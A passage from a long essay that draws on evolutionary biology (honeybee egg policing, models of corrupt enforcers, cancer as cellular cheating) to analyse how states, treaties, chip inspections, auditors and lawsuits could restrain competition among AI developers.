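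Pinker replies in *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) that scattered remains from thinly spread bands could never be overwhelming evidence that war is a recent invention. The point is fair, but it also weakens the 15% figure.

Other evidence mostly points to lower numbers. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson discusses a study that attributed about 2% of deaths in early populations to killing. Among 2,363 European farmers who lived before states existed, about 11% had head injuries and 3% had lethal ones, according to *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*. These figures leave out wounds that did not reach the skull.

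The disagreement matters a great deal for Hobbes's argument. If people lived for 30 years on average, about 3,300 in every 100,000 died each year, so a violent share of 15% would mean about 500 violent deaths per 100,000 a year, and a share of 2% would mean about 67. The European homicide rate in the fifteenth century was about 41 per 100,000, not counting deaths in war. If the higher estimate is right, even a medieval state came with far less violence, but if the lower one is right, most of the improvement came thousands of years after the first states.

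Turchin notes in History News Network's *The War over War* that the anthropologist Douglas Fry, one of Pinker's main critics, accepts Pinker's overall trend of declining violence for the roughly 5,000 years since the first states. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* reports that Fry's review of 21 small-scale societies attributed 56% of violent deaths to fighting within communities and 38% to fighting between them. A sovereign who stopped all killing within communities would therefore not have prevented a large part of the violence in these societies.

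### Why rulers suppressed private violence

Self-interest alone could lead rulers to disarm their subjects. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers suppressed armed rivals at home so that they could collect taxes, which paid for wars against rivals abroad. Victory brought more territory to tax. Merchants and peasants gained some protection, but often from dangers that rulers had created.

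*Organized violence as a never-ending story?* quotes the economist Douglass North and his co-authors, who describe a more cooperative route in which the most powerful members of a society agree to arrangements that reduce what each can gain by fighting. These arrangements nearly fit the definition of a suppressor, although the powerful also decide what everyone else receives.

Homicide figures exclude deaths in the wars that Tilly describes. In the early seventeenth century, the homicide rate in Germany and Switzerland was about 11 per 100,000. At that rate, homicide would kill about 0.3% of the population over thirty years. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands, mostly through hunger and disease.

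Tilly's account suggests a motive for regulating AI that has little to do with safety. A government might stop its developers from undercutting one another so that it can combine their computing power, staff and models against a rival country. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

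### Are states higher-level units?

If states were higher-level units in the biological sense, selection among them might favour those that restrain their members well. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues that humanity is now going through a major evolutionary transition. Over 12,000 years, the largest societies grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had two to four distinct roles, the first city-states had more than ten, and the US government now lists 5,412 occupations. Carmel considers people almost inseparable from society because few could survive and raise children outside it.

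Other supporters of a human transition place it at very different times. Carmel and colleagues describe one proposal in which the new unit is a tribe with its own culture, more than half a million years ago, and another in which it is the Neolithic farming community. It is therefore doubtful that they are all describing the same event.

In *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*, Stearns (2007) suggested that the transition may have stopped. In Carmel's summary, culture favours cooperation less strongly once people divide their loyalties among many groups. An AI researcher may be a citizen of one country, work for a company based in another and have investments in a third. Such ties weaken a state's control over the researcher, but they can give people in rival states a reason to avoid conflict.

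Nejad Kourki quotes Daniel McShea's four reasons for doubting that humans are going through a transition:

- People's ties cut across groups, which undermines any strict hierarchy.
- Societies seem to evolve mainly by lasting or growing, whereas the complex adaptations of organisms come from differences in reproduction.
- People's specialisation is mostly behavioural and reversible. An engineer can become a regulator, but a liver cell cannot become a neuron.
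- People have shown little sign of becoming simpler, as cells did inside bodies.

Nejad Kourki considers the point about reproduction decisive. States persist, expand and conquer, but they rarely produce offspring states that inherit their features. Carmel replies that societies can evolve through changes in behaviour, without extinction or reproductive specialisation. That is true, but counting such changes as a "transition" gives the word a much broader meaning than it has for cells.

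States can restrain developers without being organisms, but these doubts make it unwise to rely on selection among states to improve regulation. Countries with good AI rules may not replace those with bad ones, and could themselves be replaced if their rules slow them down.

### Peace inside, rivalry outside

Hobbes knew that no higher authority rules over sovereigns. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but thought their conflict caused less misery than war among individuals because kings protect their subjects' work. His argument is less reassuring when competition between states could produce an AI system that none of them can control.

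A national regulator can therefore end a domestic race without ending the international one. Whether it makes the international race worse is less clear. Suppose six developers work in two rival countries, three in each. In Frank's basic model, competitiveness among *N* unrelated parties settles at 1 − 1/*N*, or 0.83 for six. If each government made its three developers act as one, *N* would fall to two and competitiveness to 0.5. Fewer competitors should therefore race less fiercely, as long as they are competing for the same thing.

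But governments also want military power, and they can fund a race that investors would abandon. They can also keep dangerous work secret, so rivals have to guess how far it has progressed. Domestic regulation is most likely to intensify the race between countries when it comes with military aims, public funding and secrecy, as it would in a Manhattan Project for AI.

Assadi sets out three conditions that could stop competition from deciding what happens to the world. The early spread of farming is an example of what happens without any of them. The first farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land and others had to farm, move or die. Almost nobody would have chosen this outcome. The three conditions are:

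- a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage;
- strong multilateral coordination, in which separate states agree to restrain themselves;
- a strong defensive advantage, which would let a state ignore its competitors and stay safe.

If at least one of the three conditions is necessary to prevent competition from deciding the future, the chance that competition does decide it is at least the chance that all three fail. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage given both. The chance that all three fail is then 31.5%. Assadi does not defend particular figures, but uses the calculation to show how confident someone must be about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

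A world government would suppress competition between states most completely, but states could create one only by giving up their armies or losing a war. It would also have no rival worlds, which removes one pressure to govern well. A defensive advantage would be simpler because it needs no agreement. It protected some hunter-gatherers on remote islands until ships could reach them. It is unclear whether AI will favour defence, and defences against foreign attack would not protect a country from a pandemic that began with someone else's AI model. For the near future, that leaves coordination through treaties.

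### What treaties can do

Assadi gives two reasons why states fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides. They may have different information about each other's strength, and they cannot bind themselves to keep their word. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The stronger country can then use its new territory to make further demands, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now. An AI agreement has the same problem if one side could use a pause to prepare to race faster later.

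One proposed remedy is for states to deposit money that they lose if they are caught cheating. If inspectors catch cheating 80% of the time, a deposit of $100 billion deters cheating worth up to $80 billion. It would not deter a government that expected AI to give it lasting military superiority.

The agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, succeeded without a world government. Companies had substitutes, so states gave up little by complying. Scientists could also detect violations in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, and training one leaves no chemical trace for scientists to detect.

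Arms control is a closer comparison. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and stationed some permanently outside a missile factory. On-site inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

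The treaty worked well while inspectors could count large objects and both governments still wanted it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing it. A trained model is easier to hide than a missile and can be copied in minutes, so an AI treaty would have to control something that inspectors can count.

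### Checking chips and data centres

Most proposals therefore focus on chips. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the common threshold in American bills. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Other proposals are much more modest. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on a list of unacceptable AI behaviours and uses by the end of 2026.

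Chips are fairly easy to monitor because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre with a hundred thousand of them uses as much electricity as a small city. A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. If a reply to a signal arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres from the sender, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

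Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors rerun a few short segments to check that the record could have produced the fingerprints. They need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one used for that run.

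The monitoring system must itself be trustworthy. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked sound but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have kept weapons it claimed to have dismantled. Rivals who jointly designed a monitoring chip would each have to worry that the other had hidden a similar flaw in it.

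An unequal supply of chips makes the terms harder to agree on. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The estimate compares only two sites, but it suggests a large American lead. An equal cap would restrict the United States more, while a freeze at present levels would keep China behind.

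The United States could also use its lead to bargain. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds trying to build weapons in violation of their treaty obligations. The United States could similarly offer China advanced chips in exchange for inspections. China would have less reason to accept if Chinese buyers could already get the chips illegally.

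Smuggled chips are also the ones inspectors are least likely to sample. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

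If each performed a quadrillion operations a second, 140,000 such chips in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days, and a run at the draft treaty's limit in about two hours. Inspectors who waited for signs of forbidden training would probably arrive too late, so they would have to find the undeclared chips before anyone used them.

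## Who polices the police

Inspectors, regulators and auditors who restrain AI developers have interests of their own, and so do enforcers in nature. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg helps spread her own genes, and biologists can calculate when egg-eating has this effect.

### Why honeybee workers remove one another's eggs

Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A male therefore gets all his genes from his mother. Frank uses this to compare a worker's relatedness to the different males her colony might raise.

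Take a gene in one of the queen's sons. The chance that a worker inherited the same copy from the queen is 1/2, so her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. A gene in another worker's son is equally likely to have come from the queen or from that other worker's father. If it came from the queen, the first worker again has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, which contributes 1/4. If it came from the father, she carries it only if she has the same father, because a male passes all his genes to every daughter. Write *n* for the queen's effective number of mates, defined so that two workers share a father with probability 1/*n*. This route contributes 1/(2*n*), and her relatedness to another worker's son is

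1/4 + 1/(2*n*).

If the queen mates once, the average relatedness between workers is 0.75, and a worker's genes do better if she leaves other workers' eggs alone. With two mates, it is 0.5, and a worker is equally related to other workers' sons and the queen's sons. With ten, it is 0.30, so a worker's genes do better if she eats another worker's egg and one of the queen's takes its place. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males.

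A worker's son may displace more or fewer than one of the queen's sons. If he displaces *α* of them, selection favors policing when *α*/2 is greater than a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons. That requires an *α* above 0.6 if the queen has mated with ten males and above 1.5 if she has mated with one. European hornet workers remove one another's eggs although most hornet queens mate only once, perhaps because laying workers disrupt the colony's other work enough to raise *α* above 1.5.

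Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested the theory on honeybees in 1989. They placed male eggs from queens and from workers in the combs of other colonies. Within a day, the bees had removed almost all the workers' eggs but far fewer of the queens'. In a normal honeybee colony, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

This kind of policing moves reproduction from one class of bees to another, and Frank points out that it need not make the colony more productive. It would if workers responded by laying less and working more, but in 2003 he knew of no evidence that they did. In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers tried to lay in species where policing removed more of their eggs. In colonies that had lost their queen, and therefore most of their policing, fewer workers laid in species whose workers were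 more closely related. Ten species is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that policing deters workers from laying as well as removing the eggs they lay.

A regulator can also shift business from some companies to others without making anyone safer, for example by requiring paperwork that only the largest developers can afford. Evidence that a rule hurts some developers therefore doesn't show that it reduces racing.

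### Police who cheat

In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the queen and egg-laying workers seem to do most of the policing, according to *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012). People can behave similarly. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in which participants who contributed nothing to a common fund punished others as much as the contributors did.

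Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled such corrupt policing in *Power and Corruption* (2011). Individuals meet in pairs, and each one cooperates or cheats. Some are also enforcers, who take a loss to punish any cheat they meet. Corrupt enforcers cheat as well, but because of their power they are punished less than ordinary cheats.

Suppose that two cooperators who meet get 3 points each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 1. A punisher loses 0.5, an ordinary cheat loses 4 when punished, and a corrupt enforcer loses *x*. Two corrupt enforcers who meet punish each other, so each loses *x* + 0.5. Cooperators can survive among them only if that loss is more than the 1 point that a cooperator loses to a corrupt enforcer. The loss must also be less than 4, or ordinary cheats will do better and replace the corrupt enforcers. In this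 example, corrupt policing therefore sustains cooperation when *x* is between 0.5 and 3.5.

| Penalty for corrupt enforcers (*x*) | Long-run outcome | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the same as for everyone | Ordinary cheats take over | 0 |
| 2.5 | Two-thirds cooperators, one-third corrupt enforcers | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | Half cooperators, half corrupt enforcers | 1 |
| 0.25 | Everyone is a corrupt enforcer | −0.75 |

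(Each case starts with cooperators, corrupt enforcers and a few ordinary cheats.)

Some privilege compensates enforcers for what they lose by punishing, but too much leaves everyone worse off than if nobody enforced anything. During the Egyptian uprising, the biologist Wilkins (2011), in *Egypt Week*, similarly concluded from the model that a society can tolerate some hypocrisy from its leaders, but that too much destroys collective action.

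Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that enforcers should always face lighter penalties than other people. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin revised this conclusion a year later. They noted that corruption in real societies goes with more crime and less trust, and they added to the model a very small reward that cooperators give enforcers, which could be just extra status. Honest policing then becomes stable if the penalty for cheating is greater than the temptation to cheat, for both enforcers and everyone else. In the example, the temptation is 1 point (4 instead of 3), and a society of honest enforcers would average 3 points.

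But honest and corrupt policing can both be stable under the same penalties, as in the example when *x* is 1.5. In the simulations, populations that began with almost entirely cooperators never reached honest policing directly. They ended up with universal cheating or corrupt policing, and a corrupt population could then become honest if penalties grew harsher and more equal. For AI, this supports paying inspectors well and making them as liable for false reports as developers are. It also suggests setting those terms at the start, because a corrupt arrangement does not collapse on its own.

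Honesty is not necessarily permanent either. In a 2019 model of bribery from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, corruption and cooperation can rise and fall in cycles.

### Enforcers who watch one another

One answer to the problem of corrupt enforcers is to have them police each other. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, model a population in which everyone is either a producer or an enforcer. Each round has three steps:

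1. Producers meet in pairs. Cooperating costs a producer *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*.
2. An enforcer taxes each pair at a rate *τ* and may punish either producer. Punishment costs the producer *p* and the enforcer *v*.
3. Enforcers meet in pairs, and each may attack the other to seize tax revenue. The victim of an attack also suffers a loss *l*.

Producers rarely meet the same partner twice and know nothing about strangers, so they cannot enforce cooperation themselves. Enforcers can give up a fixed amount of payoff, *f*, to learn what their clients did and other enforcers' reputations. An enforcer keeps a good reputation by punishing every cheating producer and no honest one, and by attacking only enforcers with a bad reputation. An enforcer that breaks these rules becomes a legitimate target for a number of rounds.

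Full cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, if

*l* > 2 × (the larger of *f* and *v*) and *p* > (1 − *τ*)*c*,

provided the game is likely to continue and bad reputations last long enough. The first inequality makes losing a good reputation worse than doing the work of enforcement. The second makes punishment worse for a producer than the after-tax cost of cooperating.

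Honest enforcers do not have to start as a majority. In a simplified version of the model, an honest enforcer gives up *f* to get information, but other honest enforcers do not attack it. If honest enforcers make up a share *s* of all enforcers, honesty prevents an average loss of *sl*, so it is the better strategy once *s* is greater than *f*/*l*. With the main set of values, where *f* is 0.3 and *l* is 5, the threshold is 6%.

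The system can still fail, because for any parameter values there is an equilibrium in which producers cheat and enforcers never punish them and always attack each other. In Mohlin and colleagues' simulations of 50 individuals over a million periods, cooperation prevailed with the main values. Cheating prevailed with a second set, which also satisfied both inequalities but made cooperating and enforcing more burdensome. An arrangement that would be stable once everyone had adopted it may therefore never become established.

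Mohlin and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which "parochial enforcers" punish colleagues who attack without cause but ignore how anyone treats producers. When this was the only standard available, enforcers kept the peace among themselves while most producers cheated. When it competed with a standard that protects producers, the protective standard won under the main parameter values, but under the second set cheating was slightly more common than cooperation.

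The enforcers in the model need not be benevolent. Mohlin and colleagues think the model fits the Sicilian mafia, which guarantees deals between people who expect to cheat each other and punishes members who steal from one another. Another example is the New York City Bar Association, which lawyers founded in 1870 partly out of concern about corrupt judges.

Firms that audit AI developers could check one another's work in this way, but they would need a substitute for *l*, since audit firms do not raid each other. Loss of accreditation, and with it the right to do any audits, would be a strong enough threat if other auditors could trigger it by showing that a firm had approved an unsafe model. An auditors' association that disciplined members for poaching clients, but not for careless audits, would be parochial in Mohlin and colleagues' sense.

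### Whose interests the rules serve

In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) hypothesize that rules reflect who can enforce their preferences and how far the interests of the powerful overlap with everyone else's.

Much of the evidence comes from anthropology. In highland Burma, some networks of Kachin villages treated all lineages as equals, while others ranked them under a chief. In the ranked villages, anyone unrelated to the chief owed him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against people of high rank required more compensation. Neither rule existed in the egalitarian villages. Peru illustrates how the overlap between the interests of rulers and subjects can vary. The Incas used compulsory labour partly for their own benefit but also for cities and a postal service. The Spanish, whose interests were short-term, sent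 a seventh of the adult men in affected communities to work in silver and mercury mines.

These cases fit the hypothesis, but Singh and colleagues selected them to illustrate it. Kümmerli's comparison of Swiss cantons was more systematic, but it measured police spending rather than whether the police were honest. It also counted only crimes the authorities registered, and the figures for 2005 and 2007 came from the cantons' own statistics offices. A police force that ignored complaints would have looked effective. AI regulators could create the same false impression if their success were measured mainly by incident reports.

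The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting ones shared. One is that the people who monitor the resource are users or answer to the users. Around Valencia in Spain, for example, farmers elect the officials who oversee each irrigation canal. These officials also meet as a court to settle disputes over water. If an official takes bribes from one farmer, the others can vote that official out.

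If AI companies applied this principle literally, auditors would answer to developers, which would defeat its purpose. It works for irrigation because the farmers who choose the monitor are also the people who run short of water when somebody cheats. Most of the people a dangerous AI model would harm are not AI developers. The closest equivalent would be monitors who answer to the public, through a legislature or an independent board. Developers would have a right to be heard but no power to appoint or dismiss the monitors.

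### Regulators who depend on developers

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few companies but costs each member of the public little, so the companies try much harder to influence the regulator.

A regulator can be captured without bribes if it relies on the industry for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. FAA officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator is likely to need even more help from developers, since they control access to their models and understand how they trained them.

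Regulators also recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies, which can pay much more. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have tested would reduce this temptation, but it would make them harder to recruit.

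Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In August 2026 the White House briefed developers on a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but would not publish it (Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). The companies do not seem to have written it, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Still, outsiders could not judge whether the tests were demanding. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Some details of tests for dangerous abilities should stay secret, because they could help criminals or let developers train their models to pass, but these risks don't justify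 withholding who conducts the reviews or what happens when a model fails.

The coalition also objected that the confidential process gives the government priority access to models. This points to a conflict of interest that most regulators do not have, because the government wants to use the models it reviews. The executive order behind the framework aims to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), American news outlets reported in May that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

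Early access can improve oversight, since officials who use a model learn what it can do. But an agency that wants a model for espionage has a reason to tolerate its risks, and one that can delay a release can press the developer for favourable terms. A government may suppress competition among developers mainly to strengthen itself, like the rulers who disarmed their subjects to tax them. This conflict of interest would be smaller if the body that approved models neither bought nor used AI for military purposes, although it would probably still need the intelligence agencies' expertise.

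### The White House Accord's auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies mainly on auditors. President Trump and six companies signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. It sets out four layers of control: teams inside each company that monitor risks, internal safety controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and oversight by an independent board committee. The vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu notes that the accord also mentions possible future laws or regulations, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

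The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
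| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and his office oversees the agencies most likely to want advanced models for their own use.

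Each company chooses its own auditor and will presumably pay the fees. It can normally replace the auditor too, and none of the five commitments restricts this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. These gaps are real, although Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter requirements.

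The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they are required to have minimum standards in place for the auditors to check. Unless a company already has an independent board committee, its managers will choose the auditor before the committee first meets.

Deterring an auditor from covering up a serious problem takes a much larger penalty if the developer can dismiss the auditor. Suppose the auditor expects $20 million in future profit from the developer and would lose it by reporting the problem. If a cover-up has a 10% chance of being discovered, only a penalty above $200 million would make reporting more profitable than staying silent.

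The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent checks found that 59% did. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is safe, so an AI auditor has more room to be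 lenient without lying outright.

American financial auditing offers a milder remedy. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client and set up a public board to inspect their work. AI companies could adopt the first two rules on their own before the end of January. Inspecting the auditors would require an outside body. Paying them from a central fund would be better still, because even independent directors have a duty to the company.

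### Lawsuits as a second line of enforcement

If developers capture both the regulator and the auditors, private parties can still go to court. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* presents a model in which some individuals can bribe a central authority that is supposed to punish them. In this model, making the authority more powerful reduces cooperation because it leaves less room for people to punish cheats themselves, for instance through civil lawsuits.

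Developers can influence a regulator in many ways besides bribery, but the result is still a reason to keep private lawsuits available. A federal law that allowed only one agency to act against a developer would leave no remedy if that agency failed.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the most ambitious suit so far, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

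The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, but the main harm in this case is in the future. A judge may also decide that halting a whole industry is up to legislators. But if the case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that no voluntary audit would make public.

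Private plaintiffs also have their own interests, which do not always favour safety, so courts can hinder restraint as well as enforce it. The chatbot users who sued four developers in September complained that the companies had agreed to slow down, while the nonprofits complain that the companies will not stop.

Someone who sues over a danger to everyone also bears the cost alone. The federal False Claims Act addresses this for fraud against the government by giving a successful whistleblower between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. A similar law for AI could reward an employee who proved that a developer had deceived its auditor. At the same rates, a $1 billion penalty would bring a reward of at least $150 million, enough to compete with the value of most employees' shares in the company.

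Such a law needs binding duties, and the accord creates none. But consumer law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised a clean audit while hiding the auditor's findings could face a lawsuit even though the audit was voluntary.

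## Cancer as a model of failure

Suppression can fail even when the enforcers are not corrupt. Immune cells carry almost the same genes as the cells they police, so they gain nothing by sparing a tumour. Yet cancer causes 11% to 25% of human deaths, according to *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015).

Cancer begins with selection among cells. In healthy adult tissue, about as many cells divide as die. Suppose a normal cell has a 50% chance of dividing in each round and otherwise dies, and a mutation raises the chance of dividing to 51%. Most lineages with the mutation still die out by chance, but one that survives grows by about 2% a round. At that rate it reaches a billion cells, roughly a cubic centimetre of tumour, in about 1,050 rounds, or 11 years if a round takes four days. As the lineage grows, it also becomes more likely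 to acquire another mutation, such as one that makes its cells ignore signals to stop dividing.

### Five kinds of cooperation

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage. The term implies no intention. They list five kinds of cooperation that bodies depend on and cancers break:

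- **Limits on division.** In most adult tissues, only stem cells and their immediate descendants divide freely. Cancer cells keep dividing.
- **Controlled cell death.** Damaged, infected or surplus cells normally destroy themselves. Cancer cells resist this.
- **Sharing of resources.** Tumours release signals that make blood vessels grow towards them, which diverts oxygen and nutrients.
- **Division of labour.** Cancer cells lose the specialised form and function of the tissue they came from. Doctors grade tumours partly by how much specialisation remains.
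- **Upkeep of the shared environment.** Healthy cells maintain a network of proteins that holds tissues together. Cancer cells break it down, which lets them invade.

Aktipis and colleagues found cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. In one survey in the Philippines, 39% of the massive *Porites* corals had tumours. Aktipis and colleagues call cheating on cell division and cell death "demographic", because it changes the number of cells, and the other three kinds "economic". Every case they reviewed involved both. However, they often inferred the kind of cheating from a growth's appearance, and a disorganised lump counts as both by definition, which weakens this evidence.

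### Layers of defence

A cancer has to get past several defences. Inside the cell, tumour-suppressor genes such as *TP53* respond to damaged DNA by halting division or triggering cell death. Tissue structure is another defence. The lining of the intestine contains many small pits, each with its own few stem cells, so a mutant cell has difficulty spreading beyond its pit. Immune cells can destroy some of the abnormal cells that remain.

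People with a weakened layer of defence against cancer are more likely to get it. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have one working copy of *TP53* instead of two, and their lifetime risk of cancer is above 90%. Kaposi's sarcoma was common among men with AIDS in the early 1980s, but a virus causes that cancer, so those cases are mostly evidence that the immune system controls viruses. *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas* also lists kidney, colon and many other cancers whose risk rises when transplant patients take drugs that suppress immunity.

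Small improvements in defence can have large effects. An elephant has about 100 times as many cells as a person, and Abegglen and colleagues calculated that a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower would offset the difference. This small reduction is enough because a cancer needs several mutations in the same cell. If it needs six, the risk falls by a factor of 2.17⁶, or about 104. The effects of six safeguards against a dangerous AI release would multiply in the same way only if the safeguards failed independently.

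### Do large animals get more cancer?

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer. This puzzle, known as Peto's paradox, is even greater for elephants. If 11% of people die of cancer and an elephant cell were as likely as a human cell to start one, only about one elephant in 115,000 would avoid dying of cancer.

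Abegglen and colleagues estimated from 644 recorded deaths of captive elephants that about 5% died of cancer. About two-thirds of these elephants died before 36, so comparing this rate with the human one overstates their advantage. But the estimate was only 7% even among the 43 that lived to 56 or longer.

African elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53* where the human genome has one. Researchers exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured the extra cell death it caused, which was 2.7% for people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, 7.2% for healthy people and 14.6% for elephants. The elephant cells all came from one animal, and 20 times as many gene copies only doubled the rate of cell death. *How elephants beat cancer* describes later experiments by Sulak and colleagues that strengthened the case that the extra copies matter. Elephant cells needed them for their stronger response, and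 adding copies to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to damage as well.

The extra copies are probably not the whole explanation. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* notes that the copies may have accumulated by chance, and *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* lists other elephant defences, including faster DNA repair. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) reports that bowhead whales also seem to rely on unusually good DNA repair.

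Recent data have reopened the question of whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species and found more malignant tumours in larger ones. They estimate that the Asian elephant has the malignancy rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, which is low but not exceptional.

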